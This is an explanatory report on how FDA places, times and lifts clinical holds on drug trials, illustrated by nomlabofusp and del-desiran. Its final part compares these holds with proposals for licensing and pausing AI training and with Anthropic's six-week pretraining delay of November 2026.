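Larimar could then give 50 mg in a long-term study, but it would have to submit more data for FDA to review before raising the dose. Because the hold had been lifted, FDA would presumably need a new one to enforce this condition if Larimar raised the dose without that review.

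### Anaphylaxis in the long-term study

The long-term study was open-label and at first enrolled people who had taken nomlabofusp in earlier trials. In December 2024, Larimar Therapeutics (2024) reported that 14 participants had taken 25 mg a day for up to 260 days and had generally tolerated it well.

By September 2025, 7 of 39 participants had suffered anaphylaxis, a sudden allergic reaction that can close the airways or dangerously lower blood pressure. BioSpace's *Larimar’s Friedreich’s Ataxia Drug Troubled by Anaphylaxis Concerns; Shares Fall* reported that all seven had to leave the study, and that Larimar, with FDA's agreement, had changed how patients start the drug.

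The change did not end the problem. In June 2026 Larimar Therapeutics (2026) reported anaphylaxis in 10 of 43 participants, or 23%. The announcement also gives the total as 41, but 43 matches the 22 people still in the study plus the 21 who had left. All ten recovered after standard treatment.

### Why the four-week groups did not show the danger

Friedreich's Ataxia News' *Nomlabofusp (CTI-1601) at high dose safely raises frataxin levels* reported that one of the 19 adults who took the drug in the four-week trial withdrew after an allergic reaction, which resolved with standard treatment. One case in 19 is compatible with a true risk from about 0.1% to 26%, so FDA could not have ruled out a rate as high as the one seen later.

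Bad luck alone is still a poor explanation. If each of the 19 patients had faced a 23% risk, the chance of seeing at most one case would have been about 4%. Something probably differed between the two studies.

The long-term study gave people the drug for much longer, but that only partly explains why the reactions appeared there. *Interim observations from a long term open label study*, a conference summary of the first seven cases, reports that all seven occurred within 42 days of starting the drug, most of them on day 1. A four-week trial would catch a reaction on day 1, though it would miss one on day 35.

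Previous exposure fits the timing better. The immune system can make antibodies against a protein drug during a first course without causing any symptoms. When the patient restarts the drug months later, those antibodies can cause a severe reaction to the first new injection. Nine of the ten patients with anaphylaxis had taken nomlabofusp in an earlier trial.

That count is hard to interpret because most people in the study had taken the drug before. By June 2026, 9 of the 32 participants who had taken it before (28%) had become cases, as had 1 of the 11 who hadn't (9%). If the risk for people new to the drug is about 9%, a trial of 19 such people would have at most one case nearly half the time, so the four-week result would be unremarkable.

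Previous exposure is the best available explanation, but Larimar would need many more newcomers to confirm it. If previous exposure made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise by chance about 19% of the time. Some newcomers may also have benefited from the safer way of starting treatment. And the four-week trial was open to people from phase 1, so some of its 19 patients may have been returning to the drug too.

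If it is right, the staged restart may have added to the danger. Patients in the four-week trial took the drug, stopped, and waited while Larimar and FDA studied the results. Those who joined the long-term study then resumed the drug after a break. Some of them might never have reacted if they had taken it continuously. FDA reasonably wanted to see the data first, but the staged plan depended on the wait being harmless to patients. A better plan might have been to give a few people a second course under close medical supervision before opening the long-term study to everyone.

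It is too early to say whether long treatment can harm people as it harmed the monkeys. By June 2026 participants had taken more than 10,000 doses, but only 13 adults had been on the drug for a year. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a slow injury that none of the 13 had suffered could still affect about one patient in five.

The drug may nevertheless be worth its risks. In the 13 patients treated for a year, a standard score of neurological disability improved by an average of 1 point, while it worsened by 1.6 points in similar untreated patients in a separate study. This is weak evidence, for the same reasons as in opakalim's open-label study. secwatch.observer's *Larimar completes rolling BLA for nomlabofusp in Friedreich's ataxia; cash $128.7M* (2026) reports that in November Larimar finished its application for approval, which relies on frataxin levels in the skin as a sign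 of benefit. An 18-month placebo-controlled trial is enrolling patients and should provide much better evidence.

### Del-desiran: no new patients

FDA can also limit how many people take a drug without changing the dose, as it did with del-desiran, Avidity's drug for myotonic dystrophy type 1. People with this inherited disease have weak muscles that are slow to relax, and often heart problems. Their cells make a faulty RNA that traps proteins the cells need. Del-desiran is an antibody that carries a short strand of RNA into muscle, where it helps to destroy the faulty RNA.

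In September 2022 Avidity announced that FDA had barred new participants from MARINA, its phase 1/2 trial, after a serious adverse event in one person on the highest dose, 4 mg per kilogram. People already in the trial could continue at their current dose and later join an extension study. Avidity later described the event as a loss of blood supply to both sides of the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, followed by bleeding. The company reported that investigators had found no plausible way for the drug to have caused it.

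FDA eased the hold in May 2023, which let Avidity move more people in the extension study up to 4 mg/kg. It removed the hold entirely in October 2024, a few months after Avidity began HARBOR, a phase 3 trial with a placebo group.

An enrollment ban made sense while the cause was unknown. If the drug had caused the injury, a lower dose might not have been safe, and FDA had no way to choose one. Meanwhile, participants who stayed on the drug showed whether months of further treatment led to more cases.

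But people who have already taken several doses without harm are not representative of future patients. If the danger is greatest in the first weeks, the people most likely to be harmed have already been harmed or left the trial. The ban on new patients also limited the number of people Avidity could learn from. MARINA had 38 participants, some of them on placebo. Even if all 38 had taken the drug, a single case would be compatible with a risk anywhere from less than 0.1% to 14%. Because such injuries can also happen without the drug, measuring any extra risk requires a larger trial with a placebo group, which Avidity could not run until FDA let new patients enroll.

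### What each limit could test

| Drug | What FDA allowed | What this could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islatravir | New trials at 0.25 mg a day, with higher doses barred | Whether a low dose controls HIV without reducing blood counts | Whether any monthly dose could safely prevent HIV |
| Nomlabofusp | Four weeks at 25 mg, then four weeks at 50 mg after a review | Common early reactions, and how far frataxin levels rise | Most of the risk of returning to the drug after a break, and harm from months of treatment |
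| Del-desiran | Continued dosing of people already enrolled | Effects of longer treatment in people who had tolerated the drug so far | The rate of a rare injury, and the risk to new patients |

Islatravir was the easiest of the three to test because its harm could be measured in everyone's blood. On 60 mg a month, the average difference from placebo was about 26 percentage points. Given how much counts varied between people, 20 participants in each group would usually have been enough to detect it. A group that small could easily miss an all-or-nothing reaction that affects 1 person in 20. Merck could also use the size of the fall at several doses to predict a safe dose, while Avidity had only a single injury to work from.

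Nomlabofusp's review step had a different weakness. FDA controlled the dose, but the patients who reacted seem to have differed from the others mainly in whether they had taken the drug before. A cap on training compute could fail in the same way. It would help with dangers that grow with the size of a training run, but testing only the first small model might reveal little about a danger that depends on how long a model works unsupervised or which tools its users give it.

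## How often trials are held, how long holds last and how they end

The holds on tanezumab, islatravir and del-desiran are well documented because the drugs' makers told investors about them. FDA imposes hundreds of holds a year, and most attract no attention. The available counts suggest that FDA places fewer than one in ten new drug programs on hold at the start, that most holds end within a year, and that FDA usually answers a complete response on time. They contain much less information about what happens to patients after a trial resumes.

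### How common holds are

| What the count covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,410 new INDs at FDA's drug center | Fiscal year 2013 | 125 on hold within 30 days (8.9%), more than half of them active within a year |
| 956 cancer products | INDs submitted from 2014 to 2017 | 75 on hold (7.8%) |
| All holds by the drug center | Fiscal year 2022 | 259 full, 121 partial |
| All holds by the biologics center | Calendar year 2022 | 115, including 70 on cell and gene therapies |
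| 33 cell and gene therapy holds that became public | 2020 to 2022 | About 80% lifted, after 6.2 months on average |

The 2013 figure is the most useful base rate because it covers every new application the drug center received that year. The rate was about the same for rare and common diseases, and for companies and academic researchers.

The cancer figures come from an FDA analysis described in an article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2024). About two thirds of the 75 holds came before a phase 1 trial began, so FDA stopped only about 5% of these products at the start. The usual problems were general safety, the starting dose, the plan for raising it, and the choice of patients.

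There is no comparable rate for trials already under way, because nobody has published how many trials were running and could have been stopped. But holds on such trials are common. According to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023), which used FDA figures, the drug center's lowest annual total in 12 years was 198 holds, so if 125 of the holds in 2013 were on new INDs, at least 70 or so must have been on older ones.

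Partial holds made up 32% of the drug center's holds in 2022. Bioprocess Online (2023) explains that a new IND is more likely to get a full hold, while an active IND is more likely to get a partial one. A new IND often contains only one trial, so there may be nothing that could continue under a partial hold.

The trend in holds varies by type of product. The drug center's total number of holds rose from 198 in 2012 to 234 in 2018 and 380 in 2022. Holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 to 70 over the last four of those years.

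Using data from a records request, The Wall Street Journal counted 747 holds in 2022. The yearly average was 557 between 2011 and 2016, and 664 over the next five years. Pink Sheet's figures for the two centers total only 495 for 2022. One set covers a fiscal year and the other a calendar year, but that cannot explain a gap of about 250. The Journal may have counted every order, including several on one IND, but this is a guess.

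The Journal also found that holds rose by 66% from 2014 to 2021, while applications to run trials rose by 43%. If both figures are right, holds per application rose by about 16%. Most of the increase in holds therefore came from growth in applications, and a smaller part came from FDA stopping a larger share of trials or from weaker applications.

### Why FDA imposes them

For the new INDs of 2013, the most common problem was manufacturing information, even though it is not one of the listed grounds for a hold. The clinical plan was second and the animal safety data third.

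An injury or a death was the most common trigger for the 33 public holds on cell and gene therapies, and FDA most often asked the sponsor to amend the protocol. Fifteen of the holds involved therapies that use an adeno-associated virus to carry a gene into the body, and nine involved CAR T-cell therapies, in which doctors give patients immune cells engineered to attack cancer.

The two lists differ largely because they cover different stages of research. A trial that has not begun cannot have injured anyone, so reviewers can object only to the paperwork, the product and the plan. Holds that reach the news tend to concern trials that have already enrolled patients. Most holds probably do not follow an injury, though a reader who knew only the news would think they do.

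Manufacturing problems can also lead to a partial hold. *Clinical Holds* (2020), the law firm Goodwin's advice to sponsors, points out that if a fault affects only some batches of a drug, the sponsor can ask to continue dosing and enrollment with the unaffected batches.

### How long they last, and what "lifted" means

The average of 6.2 months for cell and gene therapies covers only the holds that FDA had lifted by the end of the study. About 7 of the 33 holds were still in force. If those 7 had each lasted 18 months, the average for all 33 would have been nearly 9 months.

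None of the counts gives separate durations for full and partial holds, and individual cases vary widely. Pink Sheet lists a partial hold on magrolimab, a blood cancer drug from Gilead, that lasted about three months, and one on bluebird bio's sickle cell gene therapy that lasted a year. The bluebird hold applied only to patients under 18, after one of them developed lasting anemia. According to Clinical Leader (2024), the cause was an underlying genetic condition, and FDA lifted the hold once the company had a way to screen for it. The partial holds on nomlabofusp and del-desiran, and the last one on tanezumab, each lasted 20 to 27 months. A partial hold is milder than a full one but not necessarily shorter, perhaps because a sponsor that can continue some of its work is in less of a hurry, or because FDA wants to see the results of that work before lifting the hold.

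A trial does not always restart when its hold is lifted, so a count of lifted holds can overstate how many trials resumed. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* describes a gene therapy trial that FDA put on partial hold after an experiment in monkeys revealed damage to nerve cells. Only 4 of the 24 patients planned for the highest dose had enrolled. FDA lifted the hold on July 30, 2021, after seeing further long-term animal studies, but the last patient had already finished the trial in May. The sponsor decided that the trial had met its objectives and did not fill the other 20 places.

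The share of trials that never resume is harder to estimate. Fewer than half of the INDs held in 2013 were still inactive a year later, compared with about 20% of the public cell and gene therapy holds at the end of that study. The companies behind the public holds had usually invested heavily and had patients waiting, while a sponsor whose new IND is on hold may abandon the drug. The studies also followed holds for different lengths of time, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

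*Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* (Su, Pang and colleagues, 2021) found 298 suspended trials among the 9,542 it studied from China's public registry. Sponsors had stopped all 298 voluntarily. About 64% were still suspended, 27% had ended early and 9% had restarted. Of the 21 suspended over safety, 1 had restarted. China had no rules for lifting a suspension, which may have contributed to the low restart rate, but most of the sponsors had stopped for reasons such as business strategy or slow recruitment and may never have wanted to resume.

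### Why a 30-day deadline fits inside a six-month hold

FDA usually replies to sponsors on time. Its goal is to answer 90% of their complete responses within 30 days. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 gives final results for fiscal year 2024, when the agency answered 263 of 288 on time, or 91%. For fiscal year 2025, it had received 239 responses by the end of September. It had answered 197 on time, 25 were overdue and 17 were still within the deadline. The on-time rate for 2025 can therefore reach at most 89.5%, which the report rounds up to 90%.

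FDA can meet the deadline and still leave a trial stopped for months, as in the Halden example. A second invented timeline lasts 189 days, or about 6.2 months, which is the average length of the cell and gene therapy holds that ended.

| Days after the order | What happens | Does the 30-day reply clock run? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | FDA writes the hold letter | No |
| 30 to 100 | The sponsor runs tests and prepares a response | No |
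| 100 to 114 | FDA checks the response and finds an item missing | No |
| 114 to 159 | The sponsor supplies the missing item | No |
| 159 to 189 | FDA reviews the complete response and lifts the hold | Yes |

FDA's time to reply makes up only 16% of the hold. The sponsor's work takes 115 days, so a faster reply from FDA would shorten the hold less than a clearer hold letter or a better first response from the sponsor would. In the last hold on tanezumab, Pfizer took more than two years to finish its animal studies and respond, and FDA answered in about a month.

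An on-time reply counts toward FDA's goal even if it keeps the trial on hold. The report to Congress gives the number and timing of replies, but not how many allowed a trial to resume.

Comparing responses with holds does not show what share of trials were abandoned. FDA received 344 responses in fiscal year 2022, when the two centers imposed about 495 holds. The response count can be too high for this comparison because one hold can produce several responses, and too low because the user-fee figures leave out academic researchers' INDs.

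### What FDA keeps secret

FDA publishes data on how often it meets its own deadlines, including on a dashboard called FDA's *PDUFA Performance*, but it does not routinely publish hold letters. Under its regulations, it generally will not disclose that an IND exists unless that is already public. Pink Sheet notes that information about individual holds comes from the sponsors.

A publicly traded company may have to tell investors about a hold that threatens an important drug. A private company or a university often has no such duty, and even a large company may consider a hold on a minor program too unimportant to announce. The announcements therefore overrepresent valuable drugs, recent injuries and companies that need to raise money.

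The study of 33 public holds probably included no more than about 16% of FDA's holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022. Pink Sheet reports that FDA's total declined over those three years to 70 in 2022, so there were probably at least 210 in all. Another study, of cell and gene therapy holds from January 2020 to January 2024, suggested that future researchers examine FDA's review documents to better understand the reasons for holds (CGTLive, 2024).

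*Investigational New Drugs Submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, an older study of cell and gene therapies by researchers with access to the hold letters, classified every deficiency in the letters sent by the responsible FDA office. Many applications had similar deficiencies. Later sponsors might have avoided some of them by reading what FDA had told earlier sponsors.

The public may learn little about a hold, as with the one on KITE-753, a CAR T-cell therapy for lymphoma. Gilead disclosed it on an earnings call on October 29, 2026, according to *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials* (Gibney, 2026). The hold covered two trials run by Kite, Gilead's cell therapy business, and began as a voluntary pause to investigate safety. The article's summary wrongly attributes the hold to Gilead, since only FDA can place one. The case fits the biologics center's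 2023 procedure, under which a company's own safety pause can lead directly to an FDA hold. Without the hold letter, outsiders cannot compare Gilead's account of the problem with FDA's.

FDA has tried publishing another kind of letter, the complete response letter, in which it declines to approve a drug for sale. Fierce Biotech (2026) reports that the agency released 200 of these letters in July 2025 and 89 more in September, when it also promised to publish new ones as it issued them. In April 2026 it suspended publication after a law firm petitioned on behalf of an unnamed drug company. The firm argued that FDA had to involve sponsors more and remove all confidential information. On July 10, days after confirming the pause, FDA posted 14 more letters.

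*Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) interviews the legal scholar Gabriela Lenarczyk, who supports publishing the letters. Lenarczyk argues that they let developers learn from others' mistakes, while company statements may be accurate but are selective. The European Medicines Agency usually publishes an account of its refusals and lets companies propose deletions, which they must justify. FDA could do the same.

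The case for publishing hold letters is at least as strong, since they concern risks to people in trials, some of whom may be deciding whether to continue. The objection is also stronger, because a drug in early testing is further from the market and a competitor could gain more from details of its chemistry or manufacture. FDA could meet much of this objection by publishing a short summary of the safety problem and the conditions for restarting, without the manufacturing details. FDA has proposed a rule on releasing complete response letters and has asked Congress for explicit authority to release them, but neither proposal would produce such summaries, because both concern drugs whose sponsors have already applied to sell them.

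AI developers would have similar reasons to keep the details of a halted training run private. If a regulator agreed to keep all of them secret, other developers could repeat the same mistake, and nobody outside could judge whether the restarts it allowed were safe.

### The complaint that FDA stops trials too readily

Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may begin sending questions on the 29th day of its review of a new IND. He said that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions, and that FDA used to leave questions about effectiveness until phase 3. On this view, reviewers who don't have enough time use a hold to get more time.

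In a March 2023 letter, two members of Congress, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, made a similar complaint and told the biologics center not to use holds to gain time for review (Office of Rep. Guthrie, 2023). Researchers and patients had told them that the center was holding some cell and gene therapies over problems that a discussion might have solved.

The letter's figures were partly wrong. It cites an estimate that the biologics center was responsible for 90% of all FDA holds, but the center's share in 2022 was about 23%, according to Pink Sheet's totals. Holds on cell and gene therapies had also halved since 2018. The letter also cites a news article, Endpoints News' *Hold the phone, biopharma* (2022), about an investment analyst's report that holds were rising sharply. The analyst seems likely to have relied on company announcements, in which case the rise may have come partly from an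 increase in the number of publicly traded gene therapy companies.

The lawmakers also asked how many holds FDA had lifted, how long it had taken to lift them, and how many holds it had placed on new INDs. They had to request even these basic figures, which shows how much secrecy surrounds holds.

Peter Marks, then the center's director, blamed the growth in trials, inexperienced sponsors and applications with important information missing, but acknowledged that his staff's workload also played a part. That acknowledgment partly supports the critics. If a reviewer has too little time to settle a problem by day 30, a hold is the safe choice for patients, but the sponsor's trial is delayed because the agency is short of staff.

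Investors make the same argument. PepGen is developing a drug for myotonic dystrophy, the disease that del-desiran treats. FDA put a hold on its planned phase 1 trial in 2023, later lifted it, and then put a partial hold on its phase 2 trial after reviewing preclinical data. Fierce Biotech's *PepGen hit with partial clinical hold, analyst blames 'understaffed FDA'* reports that PepGen's shares fell 18%. The analysts may be right, but they had not seen FDA's reasoning either.

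In November 2019 the company Regenxbio sued FDA over a partial hold on an eye gene therapy and a full hold on a related program, arguing that the agency had given neither advance warning nor a reasoned explanation. FDA removed the hold two months later. The removal is weak evidence of who was right, since new information might have satisfied FDA.

### The complaint that FDA restarts trials too soon

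The opposite complaint, that trials restart too soon, gets less attention, partly because few people can make it. A company knows at once what a hold costs, while a patient injured after a restart may never learn about the hold. Generally, only sponsors can use FDA's appeals procedure.

The magrolimab trials provide some support for this. FDA let them resume in April 2022 after a three-month hold. In February 2024, Gilead stopped a phase 3 leukemia trial because the drug was not working and patients taking it had a higher risk of death, and FDA put the remaining trials in leukemia and a related blood disease on full hold. This does not prove that FDA was wrong in 2022, because much of the evidence against the drug came from the phase 3 trial. But a longer hold would have spared some patients a harmful drug.

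Gene therapies make the timing especially difficult, as Regenxbio's more recent holds show. Its therapy RGX-121 treats Hunter syndrome, an inherited disease that can severely damage the brain. In January 2026, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*, FDA put RGX-121 and a related therapy, RGX-111, on hold after one person who had received RGX-111 developed a brain tumor. The agency also rejected the company's application to sell RGX-121. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) describes a second hold, in August. MRI scans had revealed masses on the spines of five patients treated with RGX-121 about three to six years earlier. Regenxbio said that the masses were probably benign, that none of the five had symptoms and that all were doing well.

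A hold of typical length would end years before an injury like this became visible. FDA cannot reasonably stop every gene therapy for six years to look for one, particularly when untreated children are getting worse. But it can require long-term scans of everyone already treated, which can continue during a hold without exposing new patients. A hold also cannot reverse a gene therapy a patient has already received, so early detection matters more than it does for a daily pill.

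Both complaints could be right, because FDA may hold some harmless trials over paperwork and let some dangerous ones proceed on weak evidence. To find out, researchers would need to know how often trials had another hold or similar serious injuries after FDA lifted a hold, and how often holds ended without any change to the drug or the protocol. The published counts don't include these figures.

### The 2026 effort to speed up early trials

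The government has mostly sided with those who find FDA too slow. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of measures to bring early drug trials back from other countries, including China. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reported the formal start of its pilot for faster INDs on September 15.

In the pilot, sponsors work with outside institutions, such as academic medical centers, that help prepare the application while FDA reviews finished parts. The institutions advise, but FDA makes every decision. Ropes & Gray doubts the benefit will be large, because a sponsor may spend as much time working with the institution as it saves in review.

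The changes to manufacturing requirements could matter more, since manufacturing was the most common reason for holds on new INDs in 2013. FDA has clarified what it needs before a first trial in people, and believes companies could save 6 to 12 months by not producing unnecessary data. For example, a sponsor may not have to show how long the specific batch it will use stays stable. FDA has also opened a contact center for questions about phase 1 trials.

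These measures mostly help new trials start. The plan most relevant to a held trial is an online tracker that would show sponsors the status of their protocol amendments, because the conditions for a restart usually go into an amendment. The tracker would not reduce the number of months a sponsor spends on new animal studies.

A fall in the number of holds would not by itself prove that the reforms had worked, because it could mean either that sponsors were submitting better applications or that FDA was letting through trials it would once have stopped. The same doubt applies to an earlier pilot for gene therapies in 2023 and 2024, which current and former FDA officials judged a success because it reduced holds, according to Inside Health Policy (2025). Nicole Verdun, who had led FDA's gene therapy office, is a co-author of their study, *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular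 and gene therapy INDs* (Tull, Boehmer and colleagues). A better test would compare later injuries and later holds in trials that went through the pilot with those in similar trials that did not.

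## 2023 to 2026: proposals and practice for pausing and restarting AI training

FDA can stop a drug trial because the sponsor needs the agency's permission to run one, but a US company doesn't need permission to train an AI model. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several ways to change this, some modeled on FDA, but Congress had not adopted any by December 2026. Companies still decide for themselves when to stop and resume training. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had delayed its next major training run by at least six weeks.

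### Permission to train

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes in detail how a licensing system might work, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new aircraft and partly on FDA drug trials. A federal agency would review any model that a developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. No model had used that much training compute in 2024, but the largest models have since exceeded it.

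The developer would have to apply for authorization before training began. The application would cover the model's design and data, the planned compute, the safety measures and the security of the data centers. It would also include predictions of the model's test scores at several checkpoints, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and outside experts would examine the evidence for these predictions before letting the run start.

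Suppose a developer predicts that its model will solve 30% to 40% of a set of hacking problems halfway through training. If the checkpoint solves 38%, training continues. If it solves 60%, the developer understands the run less well than it thought, and the security the board approved may be too weak for such a model, so the agency would have grounds for a pause. Salvador argues that this gives developers a reason to forecast accurately, because they would have to pay for unnecessary security if the forecast is too high, and the run may be paused if it is too low.

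Before allowing a restart, the agency could also require the developer to explain its error, strengthen its security and make a new forecast to be tested at the next checkpoint. Merck restarted its islatravir trials in much this way, by predicting the effect of a lower dose and then testing that prediction. But an accurate forecast does not make a model safe, because a developer can correctly predict a dangerous ability.

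The compute threshold is a weaker part of the plan, as Salvador acknowledges. By late 2023, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Any restart that relies on a compute cap has the same problem, because a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model each year as training methods improve, whereas a 100 mg dose of a drug has the same effect next year as it has today. A regulator might have to keep lowering the cap to hold the risk steady.

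Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes introducing licensing gradually. Developers would first notify the government of their largest training runs and later submit risk assessments. Eventually they might need approval in advance, as companies already do for rocket launches. Belfield would halt runs that broke the rules and let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late answer might mean that a chip was working on an undeclared run.

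A regulator would need a method like this to detect violations. A sponsor would struggle to defy a hold on a drug trial in secret, because the trial depends on patients, doctors and an ethics review board. A training run needs none of them, but a very large one needs more chips and electricity than a company can easily hide.

### Where the comparison with FDA is weak

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that drug-style approval would suit advanced AI without major changes. Carpenter is a political scientist who had earlier written a history of the FDA. One objection they raise is that the regulated product is hard to define. A drug has a fixed chemical structure, while developers keep changing a model after its main training and connecting it to new tools.

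A halt to AI training is difficult to define. An FDA hold letter names the studies that must stop, and everyone involved knows what counts as giving a patient the drug. If a regulator stopped a developer from training a new model, the developer could use the same staff and chips to improve its previous one. An order that covered only the first stage of training might therefore leave most of the danger in place, but extending it to all model development might also stop safety work.

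Carpenter and Ezell also argue that nobody can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms, and that the harms can spread far beyond a model's users. The drug restarts that went best had neither problem. AbbVie knew what tumor lysis syndrome was and when to look for it, and only patients in the trial were at risk. Many parties also share responsibility for an AI system, including companies that build products on someone else's model, so an order to the original developer may not reach everyone who can cause harm.

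The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, took a more favorable view of FDA's methods in *Safe before sale* (2023), by Stein and Dunlop. It recommended that regulators examine powerful models throughout their development, with direct access to the evidence, and that developers bear the burden of proving safety. *Certified Safe* says the study makes useful recommendations but does not set out a detailed scheme.

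The burden of proof matters more at a restart than at the beginning. A new drug trial can start if FDA does not object, but a trial on hold can resume only after FDA gives permission. A similar rule for AI would let developers begin most training runs after giving notice, but would require explicit approval to restart a run that had already gone wrong. This would take fewer reviewers than requiring approval for every run.

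### Agreements to pause together

A developer that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful competitor. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) propose that developers pause together. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses some of its research and notifies the others, which pause related work. Researchers then study the danger and add precautions. Developers resume only once they meet certain safety thresholds.

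The proposed scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require them to run the tests and pause.

The FDA did something similar when it put tanezumab's whole class of drugs on hold, which made sense because the drugs all acted on the same protein. Developers train their largest models by broadly similar methods, so a dangerous ability in one may well appear soon in another.

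A shared pause also lets a company report a danger without falling behind its competitors. But every company would then want to keep the tests easy, because a competitor's failure could stop its own work. A private agreement among competitors to halt development might also break antitrust law, which is a good reason to prefer a legal requirement.

Some proposals go further and would have governments agree to stop. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Belfield, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the cap is about a twentieth of that. The halt would last until AI development could proceed without catastrophic risk. That is a reasonable goal, but it is much harder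 to check than any condition in a hold letter. A country that wanted to resume could argue for years about whether it had been met.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also favors an international deal. Its *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the group favors resuming development as slowly as possible without falling behind. FDA does not use this kind of restart condition, in which development resumes because waiting has become more dangerous, even if nobody has solved the original problem.

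In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in AI development. They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone.

### What companies have promised

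Developers have also published rules for stopping themselves. The table summarizes an earlier policy from each of three leading companies.

| Policy | What would stop development | What would let it resume |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | A model reaches a warning level before protections are ready | Protections that match the danger |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A model in training becomes capable enough to need stronger security than the company has | The company puts that security in place and judges it sufficient |
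| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches a "critical" level of a dangerous capability | The company specifies safeguards and security adequate for that level |

Under each policy, resuming depends on the protections around a model, so the model itself could be just as dangerous as before. This resembles restarting tanezumab trials with more X-rays at the same dose, and it works only if the protections are effective. None of the policies calls for a smaller run before full-scale work resumes.

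The companies also judge their own compliance and can rewrite the policies. OpenAI's policy let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a weaker one, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. A clinical hold avoids this problem within a single drug program, because the sponsor cannot cite a competitor's behavior as a reason to ignore FDA.

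### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of a second essay, which says that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) and security for its next generation of models. By late November, the company had therefore moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, from November to January.

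The main aims of the delay were to improve the next model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights has the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic restricted several other activities, each with its own condition for resuming:

| Work | What Anthropic did | What would end the restriction |
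|---|---|---|
| Pretraining the next frontier model | Delayed it by at least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it | Better filters against misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Limited it | More testing |
| Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Barred it after training, as an experiment | 14 days pass |
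| Smaller-scale research | Let it continue | Not applicable |

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic was pausing releases of advanced models. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that existing Claude models stayed available.

The arrangement looks like a partial hold, since Anthropic stopped its largest planned run and continued with smaller ones. But unlike a drug company under a partial hold, Anthropic wrote the conditions itself and will decide whether it has met them. Rojas reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reports that it would postpone the run further if necessary. Without a published list of what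 has to improve, outsiders cannot tell whether a restart in January means that the work is finished or that Anthropic is no longer willing to wait.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work. A purely cosmetic pause would not have required this. According to Rojas, the staff came from the teams responsible for making models more capable, and Anthropic had already moved dozens of others.

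Outside evaluators might provide better evidence of whether security had really improved. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. Their role resembles that of a drug trial's data monitoring committee.

### What six weeks can buy

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the technology as a whole may be much smaller. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate.

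Six weeks is 42 days, so on this estimate more than 90% of the delay would disappear. This is probably because Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better training methods with the models they already have, then use what they learn when the large run begins. But Amodei expects smaller-scale research to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because a particular model can arrive weeks late while progress towards dangerous capabilities is delayed by only a few days.

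A hold on high doses protects patients immediately, even if the laboratory keeps working, because the harm comes from taking the drug. If the danger in AI comes mainly from accumulated research, stopping the largest training run while everything else continues is more like postponing a single drug trial.

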